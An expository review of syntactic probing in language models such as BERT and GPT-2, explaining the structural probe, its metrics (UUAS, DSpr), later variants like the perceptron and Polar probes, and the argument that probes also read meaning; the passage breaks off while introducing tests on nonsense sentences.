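# What Syntactic Probes Measure: Structural Probes and Tests with Nonsense Sentences

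## Parse trees, word vectors and probes

A syntactic probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict the grammatical structure of a sentence from the internal numbers of a language model. Language models such as BERT and GPT-2 are trained on plain text, without grammar diagrams, and represent a sentence internally only as lists of numbers. Researchers use probes to test whether those numbers encode something like the diagrams that linguists draw. The method is widespread. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, covers 147 studies that use it.

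*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the structural probe, the best-known syntactic probe, and concluded from its scores that BERT's word vectors contain whole parse trees. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) tested probes on Jabberwocky sentences, which are grammatical but built largely from made-up words. It argued from the probes' lower scores that they rely partly on meaning.

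### Syntax and meaning

Syntax is the way words combine into phrases and sentences, and semantics concerns what they mean. *Syntactic Structures* (Chomsky, 1957) gives the classic example of a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense, "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously". Its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colourless", is also nonsense, but any speaker of English recognises that only the original is grammatical. Chomsky also noted that people read the original with the normal intonation of a sentence and the reversal with a falling tone on each word, as they would read a list, and that they remember the original much more easily.

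A sentence can also be easy to understand but ungrammatical, such as "The child seems sleeping". In *The Autonomy of Syntax*, Adger (2017) changes Chomsky's sentence by one letter to give "Colourless green ideas sleeps furiously", which makes exactly as little sense as the original but is ungrammatical.

Chomsky also rejected a statistical definition of grammaticality. Presumably nobody had ever uttered either string before, so a model that judged sentences by how often their words had occurred together would rule both out on the same grounds. But Pereira showed in 2000, as Adger recounts, that a simple statistical model which sorts words into hidden classes gives the original a much higher probability than the reversal. Adger replies that such a model still yields only a difference in likelihood, whereas speakers treat grammatical and ungrammatical strings as different kinds of thing.

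Generative linguistics, the tradition that grew out of Chomsky's work, therefore treats grammaticality as a property in its own right. Adger cautions that this means only that syntax cannot be reduced to meaning or probability, and that the three can still interact. Adherents of a rival school, Cognitive Grammar, hold that learned patterns and meaning together are enough to explain why some strings are grammatical. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell explicitly adopt the generative definition, and their criticism of probes relies on it. A linguist who thinks grammar is partly made of meaning has less reason to worry about a probe that detects both grammar and meaning.

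In ordinary text, meaning also helps to identify a sentence's structure. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, give the example "the dog chased the cat from the room". The word order allows "from the room" to go with either "chased" or "the cat". Most readers connect it with "chased" because that situation is more likely. A probe applied to ordinary sentences can use the same kind of cue.

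### Dependency trees and treebanks

Linguists draw sentence structure in several ways. Most work on structural probes uses the dependency tree, in which every word except one is linked to the single word it depends on. Each link runs from a head to the word that depends on it, called the dependent, and the one word without a head is the root. Each link also has a relation label from a fixed list, such as *nsubj* for a subject or *amod* for an adjective that modifies a noun. In *Dependency Parsing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) formally define the tree as having one root with no incoming link, exactly one incoming link for every other word, and a unique path from the root to each word.

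In Chomsky's sentence, the root is "sleep". "Ideas" depends on "sleep" as its subject, and "furiously" depends on "sleep" as an adverb. "Colourless" and "green" both depend on "ideas". These four dependencies are the links of the tree.

The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. To get from "colourless" to "furiously" one passes through "ideas" and "sleep", which makes three links. Linear distance, by contrast, is how many positions apart the words stand in the sentence. Five words form ten pairs:

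| Pair | Tree distance | Linear distance |
|---|---|---|
| colourless – green | 2 | 1 |
| colourless – ideas | 1 | 2 |
| colourless – sleep | 2 | 3 |
| colourless – furiously | 3 | 4 |
| green – ideas | 1 | 1 |
| green – sleep | 2 | 2 |
| green – furiously | 3 | 3 |
| ideas – sleep | 1 | 1 |
| ideas – furiously | 2 | 2 |
| sleep – furiously | 1 | 1 |

The four pairs at tree distance 1 are the four links, so anyone who has all the distances can redraw the tree. The distances leave out the links' directions and labels, so the table doesn't show that "ideas" depends on "sleep" rather than the reverse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that this makes the task much easier. Five words allow only 125 different trees without directions or labels, compared with just over a billion with them.

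Probes need correct parse trees to learn from. These come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated with them. Human annotators either draw the trees themselves or correct the output of an automatic parser. A few early treebanks were instead converted automatically from older annotations in another format. Probing researchers use a version of the Penn Treebank converted in this way. Hewitt and Manning used its *Wall Street Journal* section, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trains structural probes on the same newspaper text, with 42 relation labels. The other main source is Universal Dependencies, a community project with over 600 contributors that annotates many languages using one scheme. Its November 2025 release contained 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*.

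### How a model turns a sentence into vectors

A vector is a list of numbers. Older systems such as word2vec stored one fixed vector for each word, so "green" had the same vector in "green paint" and "green ideas". BERT and GPT-2 compute contextual vectors, which change with the surrounding words.

The model first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, because its vocabulary is limited (30,000 entries for the original BERT). It looks up a starting vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. Researchers call the result layer 0. The layer 0 vector for "ideas" reflects only the word and its place in the sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the original BERT, and in each layer attention mixes information from other tokens into every token's vector. Each vector in that model has 768 numbers (Jurafsky and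 Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). A five-word sentence of unsplit words therefore yields five such vectors at each layer, and researchers can probe any layer separately.

Treebanks annotate words, but models compute over tokens, so the tokens have to be matched to words. If a model splits "colourless" into "colour" and "less", the word has two vectors at every layer. Hewitt and Manning average them to get one vector for the word. They regard their BERT scores as a lower bound because averaging may lose information that a better method would keep.

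BERT is a masked model. Training picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. GPT-2 is an autoregressive model, trained to predict each next word from the words before it. In BERT, the vector for "colourless" can carry information about "ideas", the noun it depends on. Because attention in GPT-2 reaches only backwards, any trace of that link has to be in the vector for "ideas" or a later word. Most large language models since then have been autoregressive.

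### What a probe does

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) sets out the general scheme. A model *f* turns a sentence *x* into vectors *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) at layer *l*. The researcher freezes this model and trains a separate model *g*, called the probe, to predict some property *z* from those vectors. For syntax, the researcher runs treebank sentences through the language model, collects the vectors from one layer, and trains the probe to approximate the annotated trees. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences left out of its training.

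*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's explainer of the method, says that a probe tests whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a form that this particular probe can extract, which is a substitute for the question of whether the model has learned the phenomenon. This is more careful than the usual inference, which is that if a probe can predict the tree from the vectors, the information must have been in the vectors, and since nobody gave the model any trees, it must have come to encode them while learning to predict words.

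A probe is itself a trained model, and a powerful enough one could learn to parse on its own. A large neural network given only the words and their order might work out the grammar from the thousands of trees in its training data, and its success would not be evidence about BERT. This is the main reason for keeping probes simple. Many are a single linear map, which can do little more than rotate, stretch and discard directions in the vector space. Belinkov reports that Hewitt and Liang tested this concern by training probes on random labels that could only be memorised. Non-linear probes often did well on both this meaningless task and the real one, while linear probes showed a larger gap between the two.

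According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues disagree with the preference for simple probes. They argue that a researcher who wants to know how much information the vectors contain should use the most powerful probe available, because a weak probe may miss some of it. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A linear probe tests whether simple operations can recover the tree from the vectors, while a complex probe tests whether it can be recovered at all. Neither tests whether the language model uses the tree.

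### Scoring a recovered tree

The structural probe predicts a distance between every pair of words. Researchers turn these distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to start with the shortest link and keep adding the next shortest, skipping any that would close a loop, until every word is connected.

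The undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS, is the percentage of the true tree's links that the predicted tree contains. Suppose a "probe" uses no grammatical information and reports only linear distance. Neighbouring words are the closest, so the minimum spanning tree is a chain: colourless–green, green–ideas, ideas–sleep, sleep–furiously. Three of its four links are right, but "colourless" is linked to "green" when it should be linked to "ideas". The UUAS is 75%, whereas a tree drawn at random from the 125 possible trees would score 40% on average.

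Unlike UUAS, the distance Spearman (DSpr) takes into account how far apart unlinked words are. It is a rank correlation, which measures how well the ranking of word pairs by predicted distance agrees with their ranking by true tree distance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Only the order counts, so doubling every predicted distance would not change the score. Over the ten pairs in the table, pooled, linear distance correlates with tree distance at about 0.77.

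Published figures come from a slightly different calculation. Hewitt and Manning compute a separate correlation for each word, using its distances to the other words in the sentence. They average the results over all sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words, so that a rare length counts as much as a common one. In Chomsky's sentence, the correlations for linear distance range from 0.58 for "ideas" to 0.95 for "furiously", with a mean of 0.79 (leaving out each word's zero distance to itself).

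The two measures can disagree. A probe that assigned distance 1 to the four true links and distance 2 to every other pair would have a perfect UUAS but a pooled correlation of only 0.91, because it doesn't distinguish words two links apart from words three links apart. UUAS also combines easy and hard links in one score. An article is usually next to its noun, while a whole clause may separate a subject from its verb. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* therefore scores each relation label separately.

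Chomsky's sentence is short, which makes the chain of neighbours look more accurate than it usually is. On the Penn Treebank, Hewitt and Manning found that the chain recovers 48.9% of links, with a DSpr of 0.58. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell obtained almost the same DSpr, 0.584, on the English Web Treebank, a Universal Dependencies collection. These figures are the baseline for judging a probe's score. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports 13 structural probes on the English Web Treebank, whose best layers reach a DSpr between 0.65 and 0.76. That is only roughly 0.07 to 0.18 higher than the chain, which contains no syntax, and the comparison is inexact because the two scores come from different portions of the treebank.

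## The case that word vectors contain parse trees

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* introduces the idea behind the structural probe with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but it is the chef who has no food. In the dependency tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", and "store" is four links away. A language model could use this difference to predict what comes next, since the story is more likely to continue with the chef stocking up on ingredients than with the chef leaving an empty store for another one. Hewitt and Manning asked whether models that learn to predict words also learn to place "chef" closer to "was" than "store" is.

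### The distance hypothesis

They did not expect the raw vectors to show this, because a word vector has to hold many kinds of information besides syntax. Their hypothesis is that one linear map, B, picks out the part of the space that holds the tree. After this map, the squared distance between any two words' vectors should equal their tree distance:

‖B(**h**<sub>i</sub> − **h**<sub>j</sub>)‖² = *d*<sub>T</sub>(*w*<sub>i</sub>, *w*<sub>j</sub>)

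Here **h**<sub>i</sub> is the vector of word *w*<sub>i</sub> at some layer, *d*<sub>T</sub> is the tree distance, and the double bars mean a vector's length. The squared length is the sum of the squares of the vector's entries. B is a matrix that turns a word vector of *m* numbers into a vector of *k* numbers.

The hypothesis is strict because B must be the same for all sentences and the equation must hold for all pairs of words. A model that satisfied it would encode how close each word is to every other word in the tree, not only which word depends on which. Hewitt and Manning compare this with a known regularity in older word vectors, where the same offset separates the words in analogous pairs.

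Using distances also makes the test depend less on disputed annotation choices. Linguists disagree about some heads, for example whether the preposition or the noun heads a prepositional phrase. A model's vectors could follow either analysis and still have roughly the same pattern of distances.

In practice no B satisfies the equation exactly, so training looks for the one with the smallest total error over the treebank:

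min<sub>B</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> (1/|*s*|²) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> | *d*<sub>T</sub>(*w*<sub>i</sub>, *w*<sub>j</sub>) − ‖B(**h**<sub>i</sub> − **h**<sub>j</sub>)‖² |

The inner sum adds up how far each predicted distance in sentence *s* is from the true one, and |*s*| is the number of words. The division keeps long sentences from dominating. A 50-word sentence has 2,500 ordered pairs of words and a five-word sentence has 25, so without the division the long sentence would have about a hundred times the weight.

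For example, if we use linear distance to predict tree distance in "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", the prediction is wrong by 1 for each of the four word pairs that include "colourless" and right for the other six. If each pair counts once, the errors add up to 4, and dividing by 25 gives a loss of 0.16.

Training starts from an arbitrary B and changes its entries in small steps that lower the loss. For a new sentence, the researcher multiplies each word vector by B, computes the squared distance between every pair of resulting vectors and takes the minimum spanning tree as the predicted parse.

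Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a separate map for depth, which is the number of links between a word and the root. Under this map, the squared length ‖B**h**<sub>i</sub>‖² should equal the word's depth. The word with the smallest value is the predicted root, and the deeper of two linked words is the predicted dependent. Neither the distance probe nor the depth probe predicts relation labels.

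### Why squared distance suits trees

Chomsky's sentence has an exact solution in four dimensions:

| Word | Position | Squared length (= depth) |
|---|---|---|
| sleep | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| ideas | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| furiously | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| colourless | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| green | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 |

The root sits at the origin. Every other word sits one step from its head, along an axis that no other link uses. "Ideas" is one step from "sleep" along the first axis, and "colourless" is one step from "ideas" along the second.

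The squared distance between two words is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. "Colourless" minus "furiously" is (1, 1, 0, −1), which gives 3, the distance between them in the tree. "Colourless" minus "green" is (0, 1, −1, 0), which gives 2. "Green" minus "sleep" is (1, 0, 1, 0), which also gives 2, and "ideas" minus "sleep" gives 1. The other pairs also match their tree distances. A path of three links is three unit steps at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between its ends is 3.

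Plain distance cannot do this for the same sentence. "Ideas" has three neighbours in the tree, "colourless", "green" and "sleep". Each would have to be at distance 1 from "ideas" and at distance 2 from the other two. Two points that are each 1 away from "ideas" and 2 away from each other must lie on a straight line with "ideas" in the middle. So "green" and "sleep" would both have to be directly opposite "colourless", which puts them at the same point, although they are 2 apart in the tree. The same problem arises in any tree where a word has three or more neighbours.

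Hewitt and Manning had found that training on squared distances worked better, but they did not explain why. Taking the square root afterwards changes neither the spanning tree nor the ranking of the pairs, so the choice affects only how well B can fit the trees. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) explained the result in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. They proved that any tree with *n* words has an exact squared-distance embedding in *n* − 1 dimensions, built in the way just shown. They also proved that for every power below 2, some trees have no exact embedding. For powers above 2, an embedding always exists, but they knew of no simple description of its shape.

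The steps do not have to follow the axes, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. If each word sits at its head's position plus a random step of length 1, the squared distances between words therefore approximately equal their distances in the tree. Placing a word this way requires only its head's position, not the whole tree. Coenen and colleagues give this simplicity as a reason why squared distances may be a natural way to represent trees, but it is not evidence that any model places words this way.

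Every tree has an exact embedding, so the existence of one for a given sentence is not evidence about language models. We have to test whether the word vectors of a model trained without trees lie close to such positions, with the same B for every sentence. Coenen and colleagues plotted BERT-large's vectors after the map and found that they clearly resembled the ideal shape but departed from it in regular ways. Prepositions were too close to the words they relate to. The average squared length of a link, which should be 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the relation. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks.

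### The 2019 experiment

Hewitt and Manning trained distance and depth probes on Penn Treebank sentences, using vectors from BERT-base, BERT-large and ELMo. ELMo, a 2018 model, reads a sentence in both directions with recurrent networks, which process words one after another. BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a full-size B for it has about a million adjustable entries.

They compared these models with four baselines, each of which contains information that would help a parser but should not be able to parse by itself:

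- The linear chain links each word to the next.
- ELMo's layer 0 gives each word a vector computed from its spelling, with no information about context or position.
- The decaying average gives each word a weighted mean of all the layer 0 vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve for every position of distance.
- The random contextualiser passes the layer 0 vectors through a recurrent layer of ELMo's size whose weights are random and untrained.

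| Vectors | UUAS | DSpr | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Decaying average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Random contextualiser | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The low scores in the upper half of the table are evidence that the probe doesn't learn to parse on its own. It was trained on the same trees in every row, yet on vectors without context it recovered fewer links than the chain. Individual words do carry some information about depth. From ELMo's layer 0, the probe identifies the root in 54.3% of sentences, probably because the root is usually a verb.

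The random contextualiser is the most informative baseline. It has the same capacity as ELMo's layer 1 but no training, and it reaches 59.8, mainly by making simple changes to the linear chain. Training therefore accounts for about 17 of ELMo's 77 points. The gap for BERT-large is almost 23 points, but it isolates the effect of training less well because BERT has a different architecture.

The map also needs few dimensions. Hewitt and Manning varied the number of output dimensions of B and found no gain in accuracy beyond 64 or 128. The number was about the same for all three models, which Hewitt and Manning found curious but did not explain. The exact embedding of a 50-word sentence, the longest that counts towards DSpr, needs 49 dimensions, so 64 are enough to hold its tree without error.

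According to the paper's abstract, the results are evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". "Entire" here means that the hypothesis covers all pairs of words. The trees the probe recovers still contain mistakes. With 82.5% of links correct, about three of the 19 links in a 20-word sentence are wrong.

Hewitt and Manning built their probe to test what they call "an extremely strict notion", in which tree distance is a global property of the vector space. They limited their conclusions to that notion and did not claim to have measured syntactic knowledge in general. Their reviewers pointed out that a probe could simply be trained to predict each word's head, as parsers do, and Hewitt and Manning agreed that a deep neural probe would almost certainly parse more accurately than theirs. They did make one broader assumption, that capturing most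 of a dependency scheme implies an understanding of English syntax, which tests on nonsense sentences have since challenged.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's explainer, also offers tentative evidence about how BERT handles subject-verb agreement. In English a verb agrees with its subject even when other nouns stand between them. Tree distance could explain how a model manages this, because the subject is one link from the verb and the other nouns are further away. The explainer shows four sentences with increasing numbers of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe keeps the subject and verb close in all of them, and largely does so even when the verb is wrongly plural, so BERT is probably not just matching the verb to a noun of the same number. But some of the predicted trees attach "the" to a verb, which no ordinary parser would do, and the explainer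 leaves a proper study to others.

Newer experiments have reproduced the basic result. In August 2026, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* applied the same probe, with 64 output dimensions, to five models, including ModernBERT, a recent masked model, and GPT-J, an autoregressive model with six billion parameters. GPT-2 reached a UUAS of 77.6 on the sentences set aside for tuning, slightly higher than ELMo's test score in 2019, even though GPT-2's vectors carry no information from later words. GPT-J's score peaked after the eighth of its 28 layers. In all five models, the probe recovered some relations much more accurately than others.

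### The perceptron probe and the choice of metric

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, objected that the structural probe's training method has no precedent in research on parsing and no obvious advantage. Parsers normally learn to produce the right tree, whereas the structural probe learns to reproduce the distance between every pair of words in the tree. To test what difference this makes, they kept the distance function and the matrix B and replaced only the loss, using the structured perceptron loss that McDonald and colleagues had introduced for dependency parsing in 2005. The result is the perceptron probe.

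Its loss for a sentence is the total predicted length of the true tree's links minus the total length of the minimum spanning tree:

Σ<sub>(i,j) in true tree</sub> *d*<sub>B</sub>(*w*<sub>i</sub>, *w*<sub>j</sub>) − min<sub>t′</sub> Σ<sub>(i,j) in t′</sub> *d*<sub>B</sub>(*w*<sub>i</sub>, *w*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *d*<sub>B</sub> is the predicted distance and *t*′ ranges over all the trees that could connect the words. The loss is zero when the true tree is the shortest. Suppose the predictions for Chomsky's sentence were again the linear distances. The links in the true tree would have lengths 2, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 5, while the chain of neighbouring words would have a total length of 4. The loss would therefore be 1. The two trees differ in a single link, because the true tree connects "colourless" to "ideas" and the chain connects it to "green". Training would shorten the first of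 these distances and lengthen the second.

The perceptron loss barely constrains the distances between words that are not linked. It is zero if every linked pair is at distance 1 and every other pair is at distance 2, which is also enough for a perfect UUAS. The structural probe's loss also depends on getting longer distances right, so it would penalise a distance of 2 between "colourless" and "furiously" or between "green" and "furiously", which are three links apart.

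Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both probes on the last layer of multilingual BERT, a version of BERT for 104 languages, using Universal Dependencies treebanks for nine languages. The perceptron probe had a higher UUAS in seven of the nine, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had a higher DSpr in all nine. The absolute scores are not comparable with those of 2019, such as BERT-large's UUAS of 82.5, because the layer, model and treebank are all different.

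They then recalculated DSpr from each probe's predicted tree, counting the links along its paths and correlating these counts with the true distances. The structural probe's advantage disappeared, and the perceptron probe scored higher by an average of 0.0006. The original gap therefore came from the raw distances, not from better trees. The perceptron probe got more links right, but this did not raise its correlation. Hall Maudslay and colleagues attribute this to its remaining errors, which they say distort the paths more.

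They conclude that anyone who proposes a new metric must justify it, and they tentatively recommend UUAS, which parsing researchers already know and understand. By that measure, existing parsing methods find more syntax in BERT than the structural probe does.

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020), Chi, Hewitt and Manning took the opposing view that UUAS is insufficient for testing the geometric hypothesis. The order of all the distances matters for that hypothesis, but a probe that only separates near from far can have a perfect UUAS.

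The two sides are largely answering different questions. UUAS is the right metric for how many links a linear map can recover from BERT, and the perceptron probe shows that the structural probe underestimates that number, which strengthens the general case that the vectors contain trees. Testing whether tree distance is a property of the vector space requires DSpr, and the perceptron probe was not built for that test. But its result does remove one possible argument for the strict hypothesis. If BERT encoded its trees as squared distances, one might expect the B that best fits the distances to be close to the best for recovering links too, but in English it was far from the best.

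One reviewer also objected that the perceptron probe cannot show whether the trees were already in the vectors, because its loss involves searching for a tree. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reply that the structural probe learns from the same trees, only converted into tables of distances. The reply seems right about the training data, but the structural probe's loss never requires its predictions to form a tree, so its success on DSpr is somewhat stronger evidence that the vectors already contained trees.

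There is also evidence against the geometry that the structural probe assumes. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) replaced ordinary space with hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree can grow with depth. Its probe recovered dependency trees from BERT better than probes that use ordinary distances. The structural probe's good scores are therefore compatible with more than one account of how BERT's word vectors are arranged.

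### Multilingual BERT

Chi and colleagues applied the structural probe to multilingual BERT in eleven languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Indonesian. The average UUAS was 76.8, compared with 47.9 for the linear chain. They also tested the same architecture with random weights in its attention layers, which averaged 52.9. The 2019 experiment lacked this control for BERT. In English, the trained model scored 80.1 and the randomised one 57.4.

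They next tested each language with a probe trained only on the other ten. The average was 70.4, which preserves about 70% of the improvement over the better baseline. A probe can therefore find trees fairly well in a language it was never trained on. Chinese was the main exception, with a gain of only 7 points. Shared word pieces may explain part of the transfer between some pairs of languages, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from a shared representation of syntax.

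French adjectives provided a more specific test, because some come before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages that almost always put the adjective first, such as German and English, recovered 86% of the French adjective-noun links when the adjective came second and 84% when it came first. If the probes had learned only the usual order of the two words, they should have done worse when the adjective came second.

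Chi and colleagues also examined the vector from each dependent to its head after applying the map. When they plotted these vectors for many sentences, they found clusters that largely matched the relation labels of Universal Dependencies, even though the probe was trained without labels and could not have memorised them. Some clusters were finer than the official labels, with separate ones for definite articles, indefinite articles and possessives. They judged the match by inspecting plots and gave no figure for it. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, treats such difference vectors as a possible explanation of the tree geometry. If each grammatical relation has its own direction, the distances between words may follow from adding up the vectors along the path that connects them in the tree.

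### Labels and directions: the Polar Probe

Tree distances show neither the labels nor the directions of links, so they cannot show which noun is the subject in "The cat chases the mouse". Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built the Polar Probe to recover this information, still using a single linear map. The distance between two words indicates whether they are linked, and the direction from one to the other indicates the link's label and which word is the head.

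Its loss is the structural probe's loss plus a second term for direction, with a weight of 10. This term compares pairs of links by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Training pushes the similarity towards 1 for links with the same label and towards 0 for links with different labels. The researchers then average the vectors for each label to get a typical direction. They give a new link the label whose typical direction is closest to the link's own line, and swap the roles of head and dependent if the link points the opposite way along that line.

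On the English Web Treebank, the Polar Probe's LAS, the percentage of words with both the right head and the right label, was 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for the autoregressive model Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B, which is also autoregressive. For Llama-2, this was almost twice the structural probe's LAS. The Polar Probe matched the structural probe on UUAS, so it improves on it only by adding labels and directions.

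The two parts of the Polar Probe's loss cannot both reach zero. In the exact embedding of Chomsky's sentence, all links are at right angles, including the two that connect "colourless" and "green" to "ideas". Both of these links have the label *amod*. If they also had the same direction and length, "colourless" and "green" would land on the same point, at squared distance 0, but the tree requires 2. Training therefore reaches a compromise between the two parts, which in practice did not lower the probe's UUAS.

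This conflict may also explain a result that fits poorly with the clusters in multilingual BERT. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how reliably two links with the same label point in more similar directions than two links with different labels, on a scale where 50% is chance. The Polar Probe scored 95%, the raw vectors 80%, and the structural probe only 74%. A map trained only on tree distances seems to lose some of the label information in the raw vectors. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the raw vectors do well because nouns, verbs and other word classes already occupy different regions.

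*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) later tested both probes on specially constructed sentences. Both performed well above their baselines overall, but they favour nearby words and do poorly on deeply nested structure.

The same geometry appears outside syntax. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B short descriptions of family trees, metro maps and arrangements of objects, such as "The ball is left of the plane". They trained a Polar Probe to recover the relations among the people, stations or objects, which are relations among the things a text describes rather than among its words. In the middle layers, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances reached about 0.80, and it was between 0.50 and 0.70 for the type of relation. A model with random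 weights scored close to zero. A good score from a distance-based probe is therefore evidence that a model represents some structure geometrically, but does not by itself show that the structure is syntax.

### The order in which layers build the tree

Most structural probing looks for the layer with the best score. *Derivational Probing* (2025) examines the order in which parts of the tree become recoverable as the vectors pass through the layers. It divides each tree into a frame (the root verb and the words that depend directly on it) and the smaller phrases attached to the frame. In Chomsky's sentence, "ideas–sleep" and "sleep–furiously" make up the frame, while "colourless–ideas" and "green–ideas" belong to the subject phrase.

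The method trains one structural probe per layer, on a weighted average of the vectors from layer 0 up to that layer. It then calculates an expected layer for each part of the tree by averaging the layer numbers, each weighted by how much the UUAS for that part improves at that layer. If the UUAS for subject phrases rose from 50 to 70 at layer 1 and to 80 at layer 2, with no change after that, the expected layer would be (20 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 30, or about 1.3.

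The data were 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, with trees from an automatic parser. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the frame had a later expected layer than the phrases in all four sentence types. BERT thus appears to build the tree from the bottom up, starting with small phrases. In GPT-2 the expected layers were close together, which suggests that it builds the frame and the phrases in parallel.

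The length of the links may explain part of the pattern in BERT. Links within a phrase are usually shorter than those between a verb and its subject or object, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* found that deeper layers are better at links between distant words. Meaning may also have contributed, since the sentences were ordinary prose, and *Derivational Probing* acknowledges that it did not rule this out.

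The study also connects the order of construction to errors in agreement. It tested whether BERT gives sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" a higher probability than the same sentences with the wrong verb form, here "avoids". BERT-base was correct in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. The frame tended to form too early where BERT-base failed and too late where BERT-large failed. The study infers from this that there is a best time to join the subject to the verb. The evidence is weak, because the comparison rests on only 16 failures for BERT-base and 17 for BERT-large, and the two models deviate in opposite directions.

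## The case that syntactic probes also read meaning

Most scores reported so far come from ordinary text, such as newspaper articles, blogs and Wikipedia, where words fit together by meaning as well as grammar. In June 2021, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argued that such scores cannot support claims about syntax, and built a corpus of nonsense sentences to test how much probes depend on meaning.

### Why ordinary sentences are a poor test

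Hall Maudslay and Cotterell distinguish probing from building a parser. Engineers want a parser to do well on the text people actually write, and they are happy for it to use meaning if that helps. Other researchers had already shown that BERT makes parsers more accurate on such text, so nobody needs a probe to confirm it. Probing is meant to test whether BERT encodes syntax, which requires a definition of syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell take theirs from generative linguistics, which treats grammaticality as distinct from meaning. Ordinary sentences contain cues from both syntax and meaning. A probe that recovers the syntax trees of these sentences may have used either kind of cue, so its success does not show that the model encodes syntax.

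Hall Maudslay and Cotterell are partly criticizing how others cite the founding experiments. They quote two papers from 2020 that use probing results to claim that language models have a great ability to capture syntactic structure, and they acknowledge that Hewitt and Manning had been more reserved. They also point out that researchers in a related area, who test whether a model gives "the keys are" a higher probability than "the keys is", had been more careful and had already separated grammar from meaning, sometimes with nonsensical sentences.

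Ratnaparkhi's *Statistical Models for Unsupervised Prepositional Phrase Attachment* gives an example of a semantic cue. The sentences "I bought the shirt with pockets" and "I washed the shirt with soap" have the same word classes in the same order, but "with pockets" attaches to "shirt" while "with soap" attaches to "washed". To see the difference, a reader has to know that shirts have pockets and that people wash things with soap. If the words were made up, as in "I plidded the snarb with glorks", no reader could tell where "with glorks" attaches.

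Word counts can supply some of this knowledge. Ratnaparkhi extracted about 910,000 word combinations from unannotated *Wall Street Journal* text and counted how often each verb and each noun came with each preposition. Without using any parse trees, a classifier based on these counts chose the right attachment in 75% of test cases with prepositions other than "of". Always attaching the phrase to the verb was right in 58% of them.

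Language models also learn from raw text which words go together. Their vectors for "shirt" and "pockets" may therefore reflect this connection, and a probe trained on ordinary sentences can learn to treat such a connection as a link in the tree. It would then get the tree right by using what the words mean. Hewitt and Manning's baselines do not rule this out. Vectors without context score low, which shows that the meanings of isolated words are not enough, but BERT's layers combine words and may do so by meaning as well as by grammar.

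Associations between words could not account for a probe's whole score, however. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, used large pretrained models to estimate how strongly the words in a sentence predict one another, then drew the tree joining the most strongly associated words. These trees reached a UUAS of at most about 50, roughly the same as linking each word to its neighbour, while the probe on BERT-large scored 82.5 in the 2019 experiment. Though weak on their own, word associations can still settle cases that grammar leaves open, such as the shirt with pockets.

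### Parsing without words

The idea of testing on nonsense sentences came from research on parsers. In *Jabberwocky Parsing* (2019), Kasai and Frank examined how well a leading neural parser performs without information about which words are in a sentence. The title refers to Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which begins "'Twas brillig, and the slithy toves". English speakers can tell that "toves" is a plural noun and that "slithy" describes it, without knowing what either word means.

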